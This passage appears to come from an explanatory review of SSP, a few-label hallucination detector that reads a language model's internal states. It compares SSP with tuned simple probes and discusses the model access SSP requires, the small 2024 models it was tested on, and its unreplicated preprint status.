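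A stronger probe might also have reduced SSP's lead. Luo and colleagues ran the competing detectors with their default settings, but Lee, Seo and Lim found that changing a probe's settings can improve its score by about as much as that lead. A stronger penalty on large weights, which discourages a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data, raised a simple probe's average AUROC from 93.5% to 95.7% across three instruction-tuned models. In the corresponding base models, reading the best layer instead of the last one raised it from 91.8% to 95.2%. None of the 12 more complex designs they tried in those models outperformed the simple probe.

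With 200 labels or fewer, a probe restricted to three directions in the model's internal states outperformed one that used all directions. SSP had its clearest advantage on TruthfulQA in this range of label counts.

Lee, Seo and Lim did not test SSP, and their AUROCs aren't comparable with Luo and colleagues' because Lee, Seo and Lim used true and false answers supplied by the datasets instead of answers the model had generated. In a small trial, the direction that separated the supplied answers had an AUROC of only 47.7% on a model's own answers. Their findings are a good reason to tune the probe before comparing it with SSP, but they don't show which would perform better.

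Luo and colleagues also leave a close competitor out of their results, although they cite the paper that introduced it and follow that paper's evaluation method. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that, like SSP, needs few labels, and two of SSP's authors helped develop it.

### Access, tested models and publication

SSP needs much more access to a model than the raw probability shift does. A user has to read the model's internal states and insert embeddings that don't correspond to words. To train the noise network, the user must also calculate how changes to those embeddings affect the middle layers. This is possible with open-weight models, but a service that returns only text and token probabilities would support only the raw shift.

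The detector scores each answer as a whole. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify which words are wrong, so it would be of limited use for a long answer with one false detail. However, it takes little compute. It doesn't require repeated answers, and in their timing test it took only slightly longer than the linear probe.

The experiments used two small models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. No one seems to have tested SSP on larger or newer models. Lee, Seo and Lim found that simple probes work better on larger models. On TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROC rose from 86.5% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 97.9% for one with 70 billion. If the same holds for answers that models generate themselves, noise may improve detection less in large models.

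Luo and colleagues posted their paper on 3 June 2025 and have not revised it since. Seongheon Park's publications page (2026) still lists it as a preprint. It seems no one has independently replicated the results. The paper links to code for several competing detectors but not for SSP.
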